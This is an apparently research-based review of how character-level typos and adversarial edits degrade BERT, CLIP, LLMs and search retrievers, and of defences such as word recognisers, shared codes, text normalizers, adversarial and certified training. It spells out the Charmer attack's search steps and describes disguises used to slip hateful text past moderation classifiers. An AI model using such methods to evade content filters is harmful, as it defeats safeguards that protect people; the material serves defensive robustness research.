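`sensitivity = E_s [ u(s) / n(s) ]`

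Here n(s) is the number of misspelled versions of sentence s, u(s) is the number of different inputs they turn into, and E is the average over sentences.

Suppose a rare word has 200 possible typos and the recogniser outputs "unknown" for all of them. With pass-through, BERT can receive 200 different inputs, and the attacker needs only one that it misclassifies. A background network might correct some of the typos and turn the rest into wrong words, producing six different words in all and leaving the attacker six chances. The neutral fallback replaces every typo with "a", which loses the word every time but leaves the attacker only one chance, and a review usually contains other evidence of its sentiment.

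Sensitivity in front of BERT was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background network and 11.3% with the neutral word. It can't get close to zero for every edit type, since a word with five possible swaps has a sensitivity of at least 20%. For insertions, where each word has many possible typos, sensitivity was 19.2%, 1.3% and 0.8% respectively.

Sensitivity also depends on the classifier. A word-level model treats all unknown strings alike, so pass-through gives the attacker no more options than the neutral word does. Under one edit, the word-level model scored 63.2% with either fallback and 59.6% with the more accurate background network. The difference in sensitivity between classifiers also helps explain why BERT without a defence fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, while a much weaker word-level model fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%.

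The gap between the neutral and background fallbacks is small for BERT, at two points. The defended models' scores in the last column are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on about 200 reviews, so the gap would be four reviews. But the neutral fallback also did better than the background one with the three other kinds of classifier that Pruthi and colleagues tried, so the effect is probably real.

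The neutral fallback's advantage over pass-through may not hold where rare words matter more. In a second task, BERT had to decide whether two sentences from the news meant the same thing. The neutral fallback replaced some correctly spelled names with "a", and under one edit BERT scored 82.5% with it, slightly below the 84.5% it scored with pass-through.

### Giving confusable words the same code

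Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit every word once, including short and common ones. Under their rules, "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions, counting the original. A defence that has to guess each word correctly will almost certainly fail on some of these versions. They therefore tried only to give a word and its typos the same code, rather than recover the exact word.

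Imagine a language with just five words, "at", "about", "aunt", "abrupt" and "abet". Some typos could come from two of them:

| Typo | Possible sources |
|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt |
| aet | at, abet |
| abot | abet, about |
| abrut | about, abrupt |

The typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so if those words have different codes, "aut" must get the wrong code for one of them. Jones and colleagues give a typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, which here is "at". An attacker can then change the code of "aunt" by dropping its n. Preventing this requires giving both words the same code, but then the classifier can't tell them apart.

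Stability measures how well a set of codes resists typos:

`Stab = − Σ_w ρ(w) · |B(w)|`

ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. The best possible value is −1, when no typo can change any word's code.

Fidelity measures how well the codes keep words apart:

`Fid = − Σ_w ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖²`

v_w is a one-hot vector for the word, and μ_w is the average vector of all words that share its code, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is 0 when every word has its own code. It falls a lot when two common words share one, but only slightly when a rare word joins a common one, because the classifier will mostly see the code used for the common word and learn to treat it that way.

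The two goals conflict. With invented frequencies of 60% for "at", 30% for "about", 5% for "aunt", 3% for "abrupt" and 2% for "abet", three possible sets of codes compare as follows:

| Words that share a code | Stability | Fidelity | 0.7 × stability + 0.3 × fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.86 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | −1.02 | −0.18 | −0.77 |
| None | −1.14 | 0 | −0.80 |

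The middle row is the best compromise. Only the rare word "abet" can still change its code, when it becomes "abot" and gets the code of "about".

Jones and colleagues built codes for 100,000 English words in two ways. The first puts all words linked by a chain of shared typos into one group, which maximises stability. It would group all five words above, even though "at" and "about" share no typo. The second starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves the weighted sum in the last column, until no merger helps. A weight of 0.3 gave the best worst-case accuracy on a set of film reviews.

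Each group's code is its most frequent word, so BERT still reads English words, though sometimes the wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned it on the coded text without adding noise.

### Checking every typo

The codes let the researchers compute worst-case accuracy exactly. Suppose the typos of "the", "movie" and "was" can't change those words' codes, and the typos of "miserable" can produce two codes. All 431,842,320 versions of the sentence turn into two inputs. The researchers run BERT on both, and if both answers are right, BERT is right on every version. For 66% of the film reviews, only one input was possible. About one text in 11,000 had more than 10,000 possible inputs, and the researchers counted those texts as failures.

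They couldn't do this for the other defences. A film review has about 10^97 versions on average, and without the codes most of them are different inputs. They used a beam search instead, and a weak one, which tried only four random typos for short words and only deletions for longer ones. These are the average accuracies over six language-understanding tasks:

| System | Under beam search | Worst case |
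|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.6% | not computable |
| BERT trained with four random noisy copies of each text | 12.2% | not computable |
| Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, neutral fallback | 35.3% | not computable |
| Codes from chains of shared typos | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes from the weighted sum | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The first three figures are upper limits, and a better attack would probably lower them a lot. The 71.3% is guaranteed for all the typos the rules allow. The lead over the recogniser is therefore at least 36 points.

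These codes lower average accuracy on clean text to 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for ordinary BERT. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so some of the guaranteed accuracy is easy to get. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, guaranteed accuracy was 49.8%, about what random guessing would score. It was much higher on film reviews, at 80.7%. That is above the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reached against a single typo, though Jones and colleagues also started with a better BERT model.

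In the simplest case, the attacker may only shuffle a word's inner letters. Each word can then be encoded as its first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order and its last letter, so no shuffle changes the code. With these codes, average worst-case accuracy was 81.4%, the same as clean accuracy, while a beam search attack reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7%. The semi-character network also ignores the order of inner letters, but these codes can be computed without a neural network.

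### Correctors on real and unfamiliar errors

A corrector that learns from examples has to generalise to unseen errors, just as a noise-trained model does. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, trained correctors on different kinds of noise and tested them on nearly 70,000 misspellings, mostly from essays by English learners. The semi-character network corrected 64.2% of them after training on random edits and 76.0% after training on a mixture of listed misspellings and errors modelled on search logs. JamSpell, a free spell checker used without retraining, corrected 68.9%, more than the network trained on random edits. The gain from realistic errors is larger than Kuznetsov and Urdiales found on most of their tests. However, some of the listed misspellings also came from learners' writing, so many of the test errors may have appeared in the training data.

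A corrector also needs context, because "whitch" could mean "witch" or "which". One that looks at a single word at a time can fix at most half of such cases. A corrector based on BERT got 72.1% right on 322 sentences with an ambiguous misspelling. But better use of context helped only modestly against attacks. In a test by Pruthi and colleagues, a recogniser with richer context raised a word-level classifier's accuracy from 63.2% to 64.0% under one edit and from 52.4% to 58.0% under two.

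*BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) tested Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser on stranger errors, such as phonetic spellings, missing spaces, removed vowels and lookalike symbols. The recogniser left "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" unchanged. The paper's own corrector needs no training on misspellings. It first lists dictionary words with a similar spelling and gives the closest ones the highest probability. It then hides one word at a time, uses BERT to estimate which words would fit the gap, and multiplies the two probabilities. For most kinds of error, the share of sentences it restored perfectly was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than for the recogniser or a simple spell checker. The recogniser did about as well as the new corrector on words with shuffled inner letters, which its design handles.

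Keller and colleagues' corrector restored the sentence about the dogs as "two large dogs rolling in the grass", but the original had "running in some grass". The error would probably not affect a classifier, but it shows that a corrector that uses context can make wrong corrections that read perfectly well. The researchers measured only how well their program restored sentences and did not test a classifier on its output.

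Noise training did better than correction for translating real user text. Náplava and colleagues put a grammar and spelling corrector in front of their clean-trained translation model and ran it on the Czech sentences from reverso.net. The corrector raised the BLEU score by 0.8 points, recovering about 11% of the loss from users' mistakes, while training on noise recovered about half. The corrector did better than noise training at finding names and labelling parts of speech in text with artificial errors.

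Náplava and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data. A model with few examples struggles to learn both its task and the noise, while a large translation model can learn both and avoids the corrector's false alarms. Pruthi and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since they had only 8,544 reviews. But Jones and colleagues found that the recogniser also beat random augmentation on two tasks with hundreds of thousands of training examples. The amount of data may determine which method is better for users' ordinary mistakes, but the number of options available to the attacker seems to matter more for deliberate attacks.

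### Undoing disguises by rule

Some attacks follow such regular patterns that a program can reverse them without any learning. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe a tool from Meta that strips out invisible characters and extra punctuation, turns decorative fonts and foreign lookalikes back into plain letters, and restores known swear words and threats that a writer has partly masked. It processes about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor. They tested it on hate-speech classifiers that earlier researchers had already retrained on several rounds of texts written to fool them. The most thoroughly retrained classifier scored 80.3 on clean text:

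| Attack | Without the normalizer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Unicode lookalikes | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Inserted punctuation | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Ordinary typos | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The normalizer almost completely undoes the first three attacks, which retraining on other adversarial texts had not prevented. It doesn't correct typos because it has no rule for them. Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write 98 hateful texts that would get past the system, and showed them the normalizer's code for the second half of the session. The normalizer raised the average score on these texts only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the specialists had used typos or keyboard symbols such as "@" for "a", which the rules don't cover. The researchers recommend combining normalization with retraining. Rules for new disguises are quick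 to write, and retraining can handle changes of wording that no simple rule will reverse.

### Language models as correctors

Large language models can correct text without special training, and they may also need corrected text themselves. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), neighbouring-key typos in 10% of the words lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

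How well correction works depends heavily on the model that does it. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used several models to clean up 1,000 exam questions before Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered them. Mistral got 50.4% right on clean questions and 44.6% when about a quarter of the words had typos. Correction by ChatGPT-3.5 brought the score back up to 51.0%, and Mistral's own corrections brought it to 47.6%. Llama 2 7B made things slightly worse, at 44.1%, because it sometimes dropped or invented parts of the question. Both small models also did harm when the questions had no errors.

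*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared correction with a form of training. The researchers misspelled only the instruction, such as "classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", and left the texts to classify untouched. Harmful character edits cut accuracy by a relative 7.7% on average. The loss fell to 1.6% when the model first corrected its own instruction, and to 5.3% when the researchers instead trained the model to represent a misspelled instruction in the same way as a clean one. These instructions were easy to correct, though, because they were short and used stock phrases, and the prompt included examples of successful corrections.

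Zhu and colleagues got much worse results when the typos were in the questions. They tested yes-or-no questions about a passage and arithmetic word problems, with either neighbouring-key slips or swaps in 10% of the words. When Llama 3.1 8B repaired its own input, its accuracy on the passages with key slips fell from 73% to 13% because it had rewritten content that the question depended on. The larger Llama 3.3 70B recovered the loss on those passages but gained nothing in the other three conditions. An ordinary spell checker helped with key slips but hurt with swaps, where it often picked a real but wrong word.

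Each of these tests used only 100 questions. On the passages, typos had reduced the number of correct answers by just seven to ten, so the gains there mean little. The failure on arithmetic is more convincing, because typos had lowered accuracy from 69% to about 48% and the 70B model's corrections recovered none of that loss.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that robustness has to come from the model, for example through training, but they did not test any such training. Like correction, it would have trouble with swapped digits. Among arithmetic problems that the models had solved on clean text, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. If 48 apples become 84 apples, the problem still makes sense, so neither a corrector nor a noise-trained model can tell that the writer meant 48.

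## Adversarial training and correctors under a stronger character attack

Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and Jones and colleagues' shared codes protected BERT far better than training on noise did, but only against attackers who kept to certain rules. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences with Charmer, an attack that can be run with or without those rules. They also trained BERT on Charmer's edits, and this worked much better than adversarial training had in 2019.

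### How Charmer searches

Charmer treats every single edit as a replacement. It adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text, so "bad" has seven positions, four of them empty. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a filled one is a deletion, and changing a letter is a substitution. A swap takes two edits. The search then works like this:

1. The program puts a space in each position in turn, or removes the space if there already is one. It runs the model on each version and records the loss.
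2. It keeps the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
3. In each of those positions, it tries deletion and every character in the alphabet, and keeps the version with the highest loss.
4. If the model still gives the right answer, the program starts again from the edited text, up to a set number of edits.

The loss here is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the attack succeeds when the loss is above zero.

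An average film review in the tests has about 106 characters, which gives 213 positions to edit. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, trying every edit would take 213 × 61 = 12,993 runs of the model, while Charmer takes 213 + 20 × 61 = 1,433.

Charmer needs the model's output scores but no gradients. It edits the text itself, and the tokenizer splits each edited version again, so the attack also works on models with subword tokenizers. Charmer made BERT misclassify every film review that BERT had originally classified correctly, with 1.5 edits on average. On AG News, it needed 3.7 edits on average, compared with 15.7 for Liu and colleagues' gradient-based attack, which succeeded less often. Against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a faster version that keeps only one position succeeded on 93.5% to 97.1% of texts in three tasks.

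In their 2025 study of certified training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with a search of every possible edit on small character-level classifiers. With one edit allowed, accuracy under Charmer was at most 0.2 points above the true worst case. Like other greedy searches, Charmer may miss more successful attacks when it can make several edits.

### Front ends without their rules

The original tests had up to five rules for the attacker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped them one at a time and let Charmer make up to ten edits in each film review. These are the attack success rates:

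| Rule dropped | Word recogniser | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| New characters must be lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| The first letter of a word stays the same | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| The last letter of a word stays the same | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| No word changes twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Words of fewer than four characters stay the same | 74.61% | 0.96% |
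| All five | 100% | 100% |

With all the rules in place, Charmer succeeded against undefended BERT on 96.65% of texts, so the codes gave almost complete protection. The recogniser did worse than in its own tests, probably because the attacker had more edits and could substitute any lowercase letter, not just one from a neighbouring key. Without the rules, the recogniser seems to have made BERT slightly easier to fool, since Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits with it and 1.47 without it.

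The lowercase rule matters so much because all strings other than the listed words and their lowercase typos share a single "unknown" code. "Mis3rable" therefore gets this code, and the classifier receives nothing that identifies the original word. An attacker can hide any word this way with one edit.

Pruthi and colleagues chose their rules to keep each word readable. This matters because one edit can turn "bad" into "bed" or "not" into "now", and if readers can no longer tell what the writer meant, a wrong answer from the model isn't really a failure. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that their attack may destroy the meaning of a word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. Their main evidence that it does is an automatic similarity score, which averaged 0.87 with the rules and 0.90 without them, probably because the attack needed fewer edits without the rules. A test with human readers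 would have been more convincing, because two reviews can have similar wording and opposite verdicts.

The argument against the rules is that real writers often break them, for example by leaving out a space or writing "cl0sed". People can still read such text, and a defence that ignores these edits offers little protection against anyone trying to get past it.

A narrower rule could address changed meanings more directly. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and didn't allow edits that create a new English word. The rule excludes changing "bad" to "bed" but allows "b4d". Training with the rule lowered the model's accuracy at classifying images much less than training without it, which lowered accuracy from 74.7% to as little as 65.5%, possibly because a model trained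 without the rule learns to treat "cat" and "car" as the same word.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that typo correctors can't easily provide robustness to character edits. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they tested both front ends as originally designed and did not adapt them to the wider set of edits. A recogniser trained on digits and split words might do better. One could also build codes for a larger set of typos, but more words would then need to share a code.

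### Training on Charmer's edits

For adversarial training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used TRADES, an objective that came from research on image classifiers in 2019. Its usual form is

`min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max_(x′ in S_k(x)) KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x′) ) ]`

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. The second is a consistency loss for the worst allowed edit. In it, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the misspelled text are from its probabilities for the clean text, and β sets how much this difference counts.

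Suppose a model gives a positive review a 90% probability of being positive, but only 40% after the worst typo. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the clean text, 0.11, to the divergence between the two predictions, 0.55, for a total of 0.66 with β = 1. The model thus learns the right answer from the clean text and learns to keep its answer when typos are added. Plain adversarial training would use only the loss on the misspelled text, which is 0.92. If the model had given 50% to both versions, the divergence would be zero, but the plain adversarial loss would still be 0.69.

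The researchers trained five copies of BERT on film reviews, letting Charmer make one edit in each text. They trained another five with TextGrad, an attack that uses gradients to substitute words. They then measured success rates for Charmer with one edit and for TextFooler, which replaces words with others of similar meaning:

| Training | One character edit | Word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.02% | 95.16% |
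| With Charmer | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer roughly doubled accuracy under a one-edit attack, from about 33% to 69%, though it lowered clean accuracy somewhat. It did nothing against word substitutions. Training on word substitutions didn't help with character edits either. Charmer's success rate rose by three points, which is less than the variation between training runs. This lack of transfer isn't very surprising, because a typo usually breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, while a substitution gives the model a familiar word with a slightly different meaning.

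The 20.34% is not directly comparable with the success rates against the front ends, where Charmer could make ten edits, but the average number of edits allows a rough comparison. Without the rules, Charmer fooled the recogniser on every text with an average of 1.28 edits, so at least 72% of the texts needed only one. Adversarial training was clearly the better defence against a single unrestricted edit.

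Training and testing used the same search, so the results may overstate the model's robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a film-review model against HotFlip, and it did far worse when they tried every allowed typo than it did under HotFlip. A gap that large is less likely here because Charmer finds almost every harmful single edit on small classifiers. However, those classifiers had not been trained against Charmer, and a model that has been may still have weaknesses that its search misses.

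### Why it worked better than in 2019

Pruthi and colleagues' adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one typo by only about a percentage point. They also updated their typos as the model changed, but in rounds, each time training on a random selection of the typos that fooled the current model. A model can memorise one batch of typos before the next arrives. Charmer searches again during training and uses the most harmful edit it finds, so the model has less opportunity to memorise the edits.

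The two studies also used different objectives and different sets of edits. The wider set in the 2024 study probably didn't make the task easier, because BERT without a defence had about 33% accuracy under it, compared with 45.8% under the narrower set. But that lower starting accuracy left more room for improvement.

The amount of training text may also matter. Pruthi and colleagues used only whole sentences from the film reviews, while the usual version of the dataset also includes labeled phrases and has many more examples. Their trained models failed on words that were new at test time, and a larger training set would leave fewer of them.

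No experiment separates all these explanations, but the CLIP study does isolate the effect of the search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text model to give a misspelled caption nearly the same representation as the original model gave the clean one:

`min_θ Σ_x max_(x′ in S_k(x)) ‖ f_original(x) − f_θ(x′) ‖²`

Their search, LEAF, tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the most harmful position, and then tries 50 random characters there. With only one position and one character, LEAF makes a random edit, so the researchers could vary the strength of the search and keep everything else the same.

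They tested the models on AG News with one edit chosen by Charmer. Accuracy was 44.5% before this training. Training on random edits raised it by 9.9 points and training with the full search raised it by 18.7, so about half of the gain required no search. In 2019, by contrast, random typos had lowered BERT's accuracy under attack. New edits throughout training and a consistency objective may therefore account for much of the improvement. CLIP classifies news by comparing representations, without any training on the task, so BERT might not show the same split.

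The gain also carried over to a different kind of text, since the model was trained on image captions and tested on news. The search for attacks during training didn't have to be thorough. With a smaller CLIP model, LEAF took 3.2 seconds to attack 128 captions and Charmer took 118 seconds, but accuracy under attack was almost the same after training with LEAF (59.8%) as with Charmer (60.2%).

### Proofs instead of searches

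Even if a search finds no harmful edit, one may still exist. Certified training is meant to produce models for which a program can prove that none exists, at least for some texts.

Huang and colleagues' interval bounds do this for neighbouring-key substitutions. To get the first ranges, their program runs every version of a text with one typo through the model's first layer. To cover three typos, it first triples each version's difference from the clean text. Carrying the ranges through the later layers takes only the equivalent of two runs of the model. The training loss is

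`loss = κ · L(clean output, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst output, y)`

The worst output gives the right class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.25, so the model learns the task before it learns to be robust.

This worked on networks with a few layers, partly because the set of typos was small. A film-review sentence had at most 206 versions with one typo, and a news text at most 722. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed insertions, deletions and any character, they counted up to 33,742 and 85,686 versions, respectively. These are too many to train on, and the tripling trick doesn't work for edits that change the length of a text.

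Their own method limits how much a single edit can affect the result. Let g be the gap between the score of the right class and that of its closest rival, and let G be the most that one edit can change this gap. Then the answer is safe for at least

`⌊ g / G ⌋ edits`

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a gap of 2.7 and G = 1, no two edits can change the answer. The researchers calculate a limit for each layer and multiply the limits to get G. During training, they divide each layer's output by its own limit, which keeps G at or below 1. A single run of the model then gives both the answer and the proof. On AG News this took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds to try every single edit.

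The models are very small, with one layer of letter filters, and adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. The proofs also greatly understate the models' robustness. When the researchers tried every possible one-character edit on AG News, the model was right on 62.1% of texts, but the method could prove only 38.8%. On film reviews, the best certified accuracy was 18.7% for one edit and 1.8% for two. Longer texts are easier to certify because each character matters less. On articles labelled as fake or genuine news, certified accuracy for two edits was 75.3%, though on only 50 articles, and the method certified some articles against ten edits.

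Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are hard to compare. But even when the researchers tried every possible single edit, their film-review models classified less than 49% of texts correctly, compared with about 69% for the Charmer-trained BERT under attack.

Extending these proofs to BERT is difficult because changing one letter can change several tokens, and there is no fixed limit on how much a standard transformer's output can change when its input does. The shared codes avoid both problems, but only for edits that their rules cover.

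Random deletion is another way round them. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a method that removes most of a text's characters at random, classifies many such copies and combines the answers. If the program deletes each character with probability p, it deletes r given characters in a share pʳ of the copies, and edits to those characters then make no difference. If the model's confidence in its answer is μ on the clean text, r edits cannot reduce it below

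`μ − 1 + pʳ`

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this is 0.54 for five edits and 0.48 for six, so with two classes the answer is safe for up to five edits. The guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability, because the program estimates μ from a sample of copies. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar guarantee for text classifiers.

Random deletion works with any classifier, but the classifier has to label text that has lost most of its characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried it on their own models with 90% of the characters deleted. On film reviews, it certified 22.4% of texts for one edit, more than their own method did. On AG News, it certified only 4.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 48.2%. These models had not been trained on text with deleted characters, so the comparison probably understates how well random deletion can work.

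## Fine-tuning BERT on misspelled queries and matching its clean output

Search engines mainly have to cope with accidental typos rather than deliberate attacks. These typos are hard to handle because queries are short. In MS MARCO, a large collection of queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing, the average query has about six words, which BERT's tokenizer turns into about seven pieces, so one typo can change a large part of what the model reads.

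### How a typo moves a query

A dense retriever uses BERT to turn the query into one vector and each passage into another. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The search engine computes the passage vectors in advance, so it only has to encode the query when someone searches. Training raises the score of the passage that answers a query and lowers the scores of other passages. A query can then match a passage that uses different words, which keyword search handles badly.

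In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) note that BERT reads "information" as one piece but splits the typo "infromation" into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion", so it builds the query's vector from four unrelated pieces. When they put one typo into each of 6,975 MS MARCO queries, two or three pieces changed in 77% of them, and at least one changed in every query. The more pieces changed, the further the query's vector moved from the original and the worse the search results became.

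### Training on random typos

A year earlier, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, had tried noise-augmented training on MS MARCO's 503,000 training queries. Each time a query came up in training, they left it unchanged with 50% probability and otherwise put one typo into one of its longer words. The typo was equally likely to be a random insertion, a random deletion, a random substitution, a swap of neighbouring letters, or the replacement of a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

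They tested on 6,980 other queries, and for each one the system had to find the relevant passage among 8.8 million. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A query scores 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, or 0 if the passage isn't in the top ten.

| System | Correct queries | One typo per query | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
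| BERT retriever, trained on correct queries | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| BERT retriever, trained with typos | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| BERT re-ranker, trained on correct queries | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| BERT re-ranker, trained with typos | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

With typos, the ordinary retriever lost most of its advantage over keyword search. Training with typos recovered half the loss and made no significant difference on correct queries. The re-ranker is a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and reorders the retriever's first 1,000 results. Part of the re-ranker's loss comes from the retriever, since the re-ranker can't promote a passage the retriever missed. The ordinary retriever found the relevant passage for 94% of correct queries but only 71% of mistyped ones.

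The same program generated the training and test typos, so these scores are weak evidence of how the retriever handles real ones. Zhuang and Zuccon give a single example of a real typo, "sydeny climate". The ordinary retriever did not rank the relevant passage in its first 1,000 results. The typo-trained one ranked it 127th, which would still be on the thirteenth page of results.

### Which words matter

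The largest losses came from typos in words that were essential to the query. About 300 queries got better results with a typo, usually because the typo fell on an unimportant word.

*Adv-BERT* had found the same in sentiment classification. It also tested BERT on finding the answer to a question in a passage. Without typos, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 80.4% of the questions. One typo in a random word of the question lowered this to 35.6%, and one in the most informative word lowered it to 23.6%. In sentiment classification, a random typo had lowered the score by only about seven points. Questions are probably more fragile because, like search queries, they are short and each word helps to locate the answer.

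People tend to overlook the typos that do the most harm. When readers saw a sentence with five typos for three seconds, they noticed errors less than half as often when the typos were in informative words rather than uninformative ones. *Adv-BERT* suggests that an error in a very common word, such as "ut" for "it", stands out more.

The two studies differ on which edits do the most damage. In *Adv-BERT*, mistyped keys hurt most and insertions least, since a doubled letter, as in "applee", may barely change the pieces that BERT's tokenizer splits the word into. In Zhuang and Zuccon's tests, the five kinds of typo did similar damage, with deletions slightly milder.

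### Matching the clean query's scores

In 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon replaced augmentation with a consistency loss, which they call self-teaching. The model scores the same passages twice, once for the correct query q and once for a misspelled copy q′. A softmax turns each set of scores into shares that add up to 1:

`s_q(p) = exp(q · p) / Σ_i exp(q · p_i)`

Here q · p is the dot product of the query and passage vectors. The training loss is

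`L = −log s_q(p⁺) + Σ_p s_q′(p) · log( s_q′(p) / s_q(p) )`

where p⁺ is the passage that answers the query. The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct query. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares.

Suppose there are three passages, one about Sydney's climate, one about Melbourne's climate and one about an actor named Sydney. With invented scores, the calculation for "sydney climate" and "sydeny climate" looks like this:

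| Passage | Score, correct | Share, correct | Score, misspelled | Share, misspelled | Part of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's climate | 3 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.245 | −0.30 |
| Melbourne's climate | 1 | 0.114 | 2 | 0.665 | 1.17 |
| The actor | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.07 |

The penalty is 0.94. The ordinary loss on the correct query is −log 0.844, or 0.17, so the total is 1.11. Most of the penalty comes from the Melbourne passage, which the typo has pushed to the top.

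Augmentation would use only the label, with a loss of −log 0.245, or 1.41, on the misspelled query. That trains the model to raise the first passage's score and lower the other two. The penalty also trains it to keep the Melbourne passage ahead of the one about the actor. This may help because MS MARCO marks only about one passage per query as relevant, even when others would be useful too. But if the model ranks the wrong passage first for the correctly spelled query, the penalty trains it to do the same for the misspelled one.

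The model could also shrink the penalty by making its scores for the correct query worse. To prevent this, Zhuang and Zuccon treat those scores as fixed when they compute the penalty's gradient, so the penalty changes only how the model scores the misspelled query. They report that this made training more stable and improved the results slightly.

Self-teaching resembles the TRADES objective that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used against Charmer, but it trains on random typos instead of searching for the worst one.

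### What the penalty added

Zhuang and Zuccon also changed the encoder. CharacterBERT replaces BERT's tokenizer with letter filters that build one vector for each word from its characters, so "infromation" remains a single unit. They trained both encoders in three ways, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the MRR scores on MS MARCO queries with one artificial typo:

| Training | BERT | CharacterBERT |
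|---|---|---|
| Correct queries only | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| Random typos added | 0.215 | 0.251 |
| Self-teaching | 0.228 | 0.263 |

On correct queries, all six models scored between 0.325 and 0.331. Typos had therefore lowered BERT's score by 0.189. Augmentation recovered 42% of that loss, self-teaching 49%, and self-teaching with CharacterBERT 67%.

Training on typos made the largest difference. Adding the penalty to augmentation gained another 0.013 with BERT and 0.012 with CharacterBERT, and only the gain with BERT was statistically significant. Switching from BERT to CharacterBERT added about 0.035 under either kind of noisy training but only 0.023 without it. Reading characters seems to help more when the model also has misspellings to learn from. *CharBERT* (2020) describes another model that adds character information to BERT. On misspelled text, its performance dropped less than that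 of BERT with adversarial training on the same data.

Some of the penalty's small gain may come from the model reading more text. In their augmented training, the model reads either the correct query or a misspelled one, while in self-teaching it reads both. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) retrained all these models in one setting and describe their augmented training as using both versions of the query. Self-teaching still scored higher on artificial typos, by 0.010 with BERT and 0.016 with CharacterBERT.

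Better training on correct queries can help almost as much as training on typos. Zhuang and Zuccon tested two retrievers, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, whose developers used more elaborate training methods that were not designed for typos. Both scored about 0.20 on the mistyped queries, close to the 0.215 that BERT scored after training with added typos. Zhuang and Zuccon did not add typos to those methods because of the resources required.

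### Real mistyped queries

For a more realistic test, Zhuang and Zuccon took 60 mistyped queries from the logs of the search engine AOL, along with versions that people had corrected. They judged the relevance of about 64 passages per query. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. The columns marked 2023 are from Tasawong and colleagues, who used the same queries:

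| Training | BERT, 2022 | BERT, 2023 | CharacterBERT, 2022 | CharacterBERT, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries only | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.297 | 0.268 |
| Random typos added | 0.408 | 0.398 | 0.443 | 0.414 |
| Self-teaching | 0.433 | 0.392 | 0.473 | 0.469 |

On the corrected queries, BERT trained without typos scored 0.722 in 2022 and 0.682 in 2023. Training on random typos clearly improves scores on real ones, by 0.12 to 0.15 points, but even the best model here scores far below those corrected-query results. The penalty's effect is uncertain, since its difference from augmentation ranges from −0.006 to +0.055. With only 60 queries, chance differences in a few rankings could account for much of that range.

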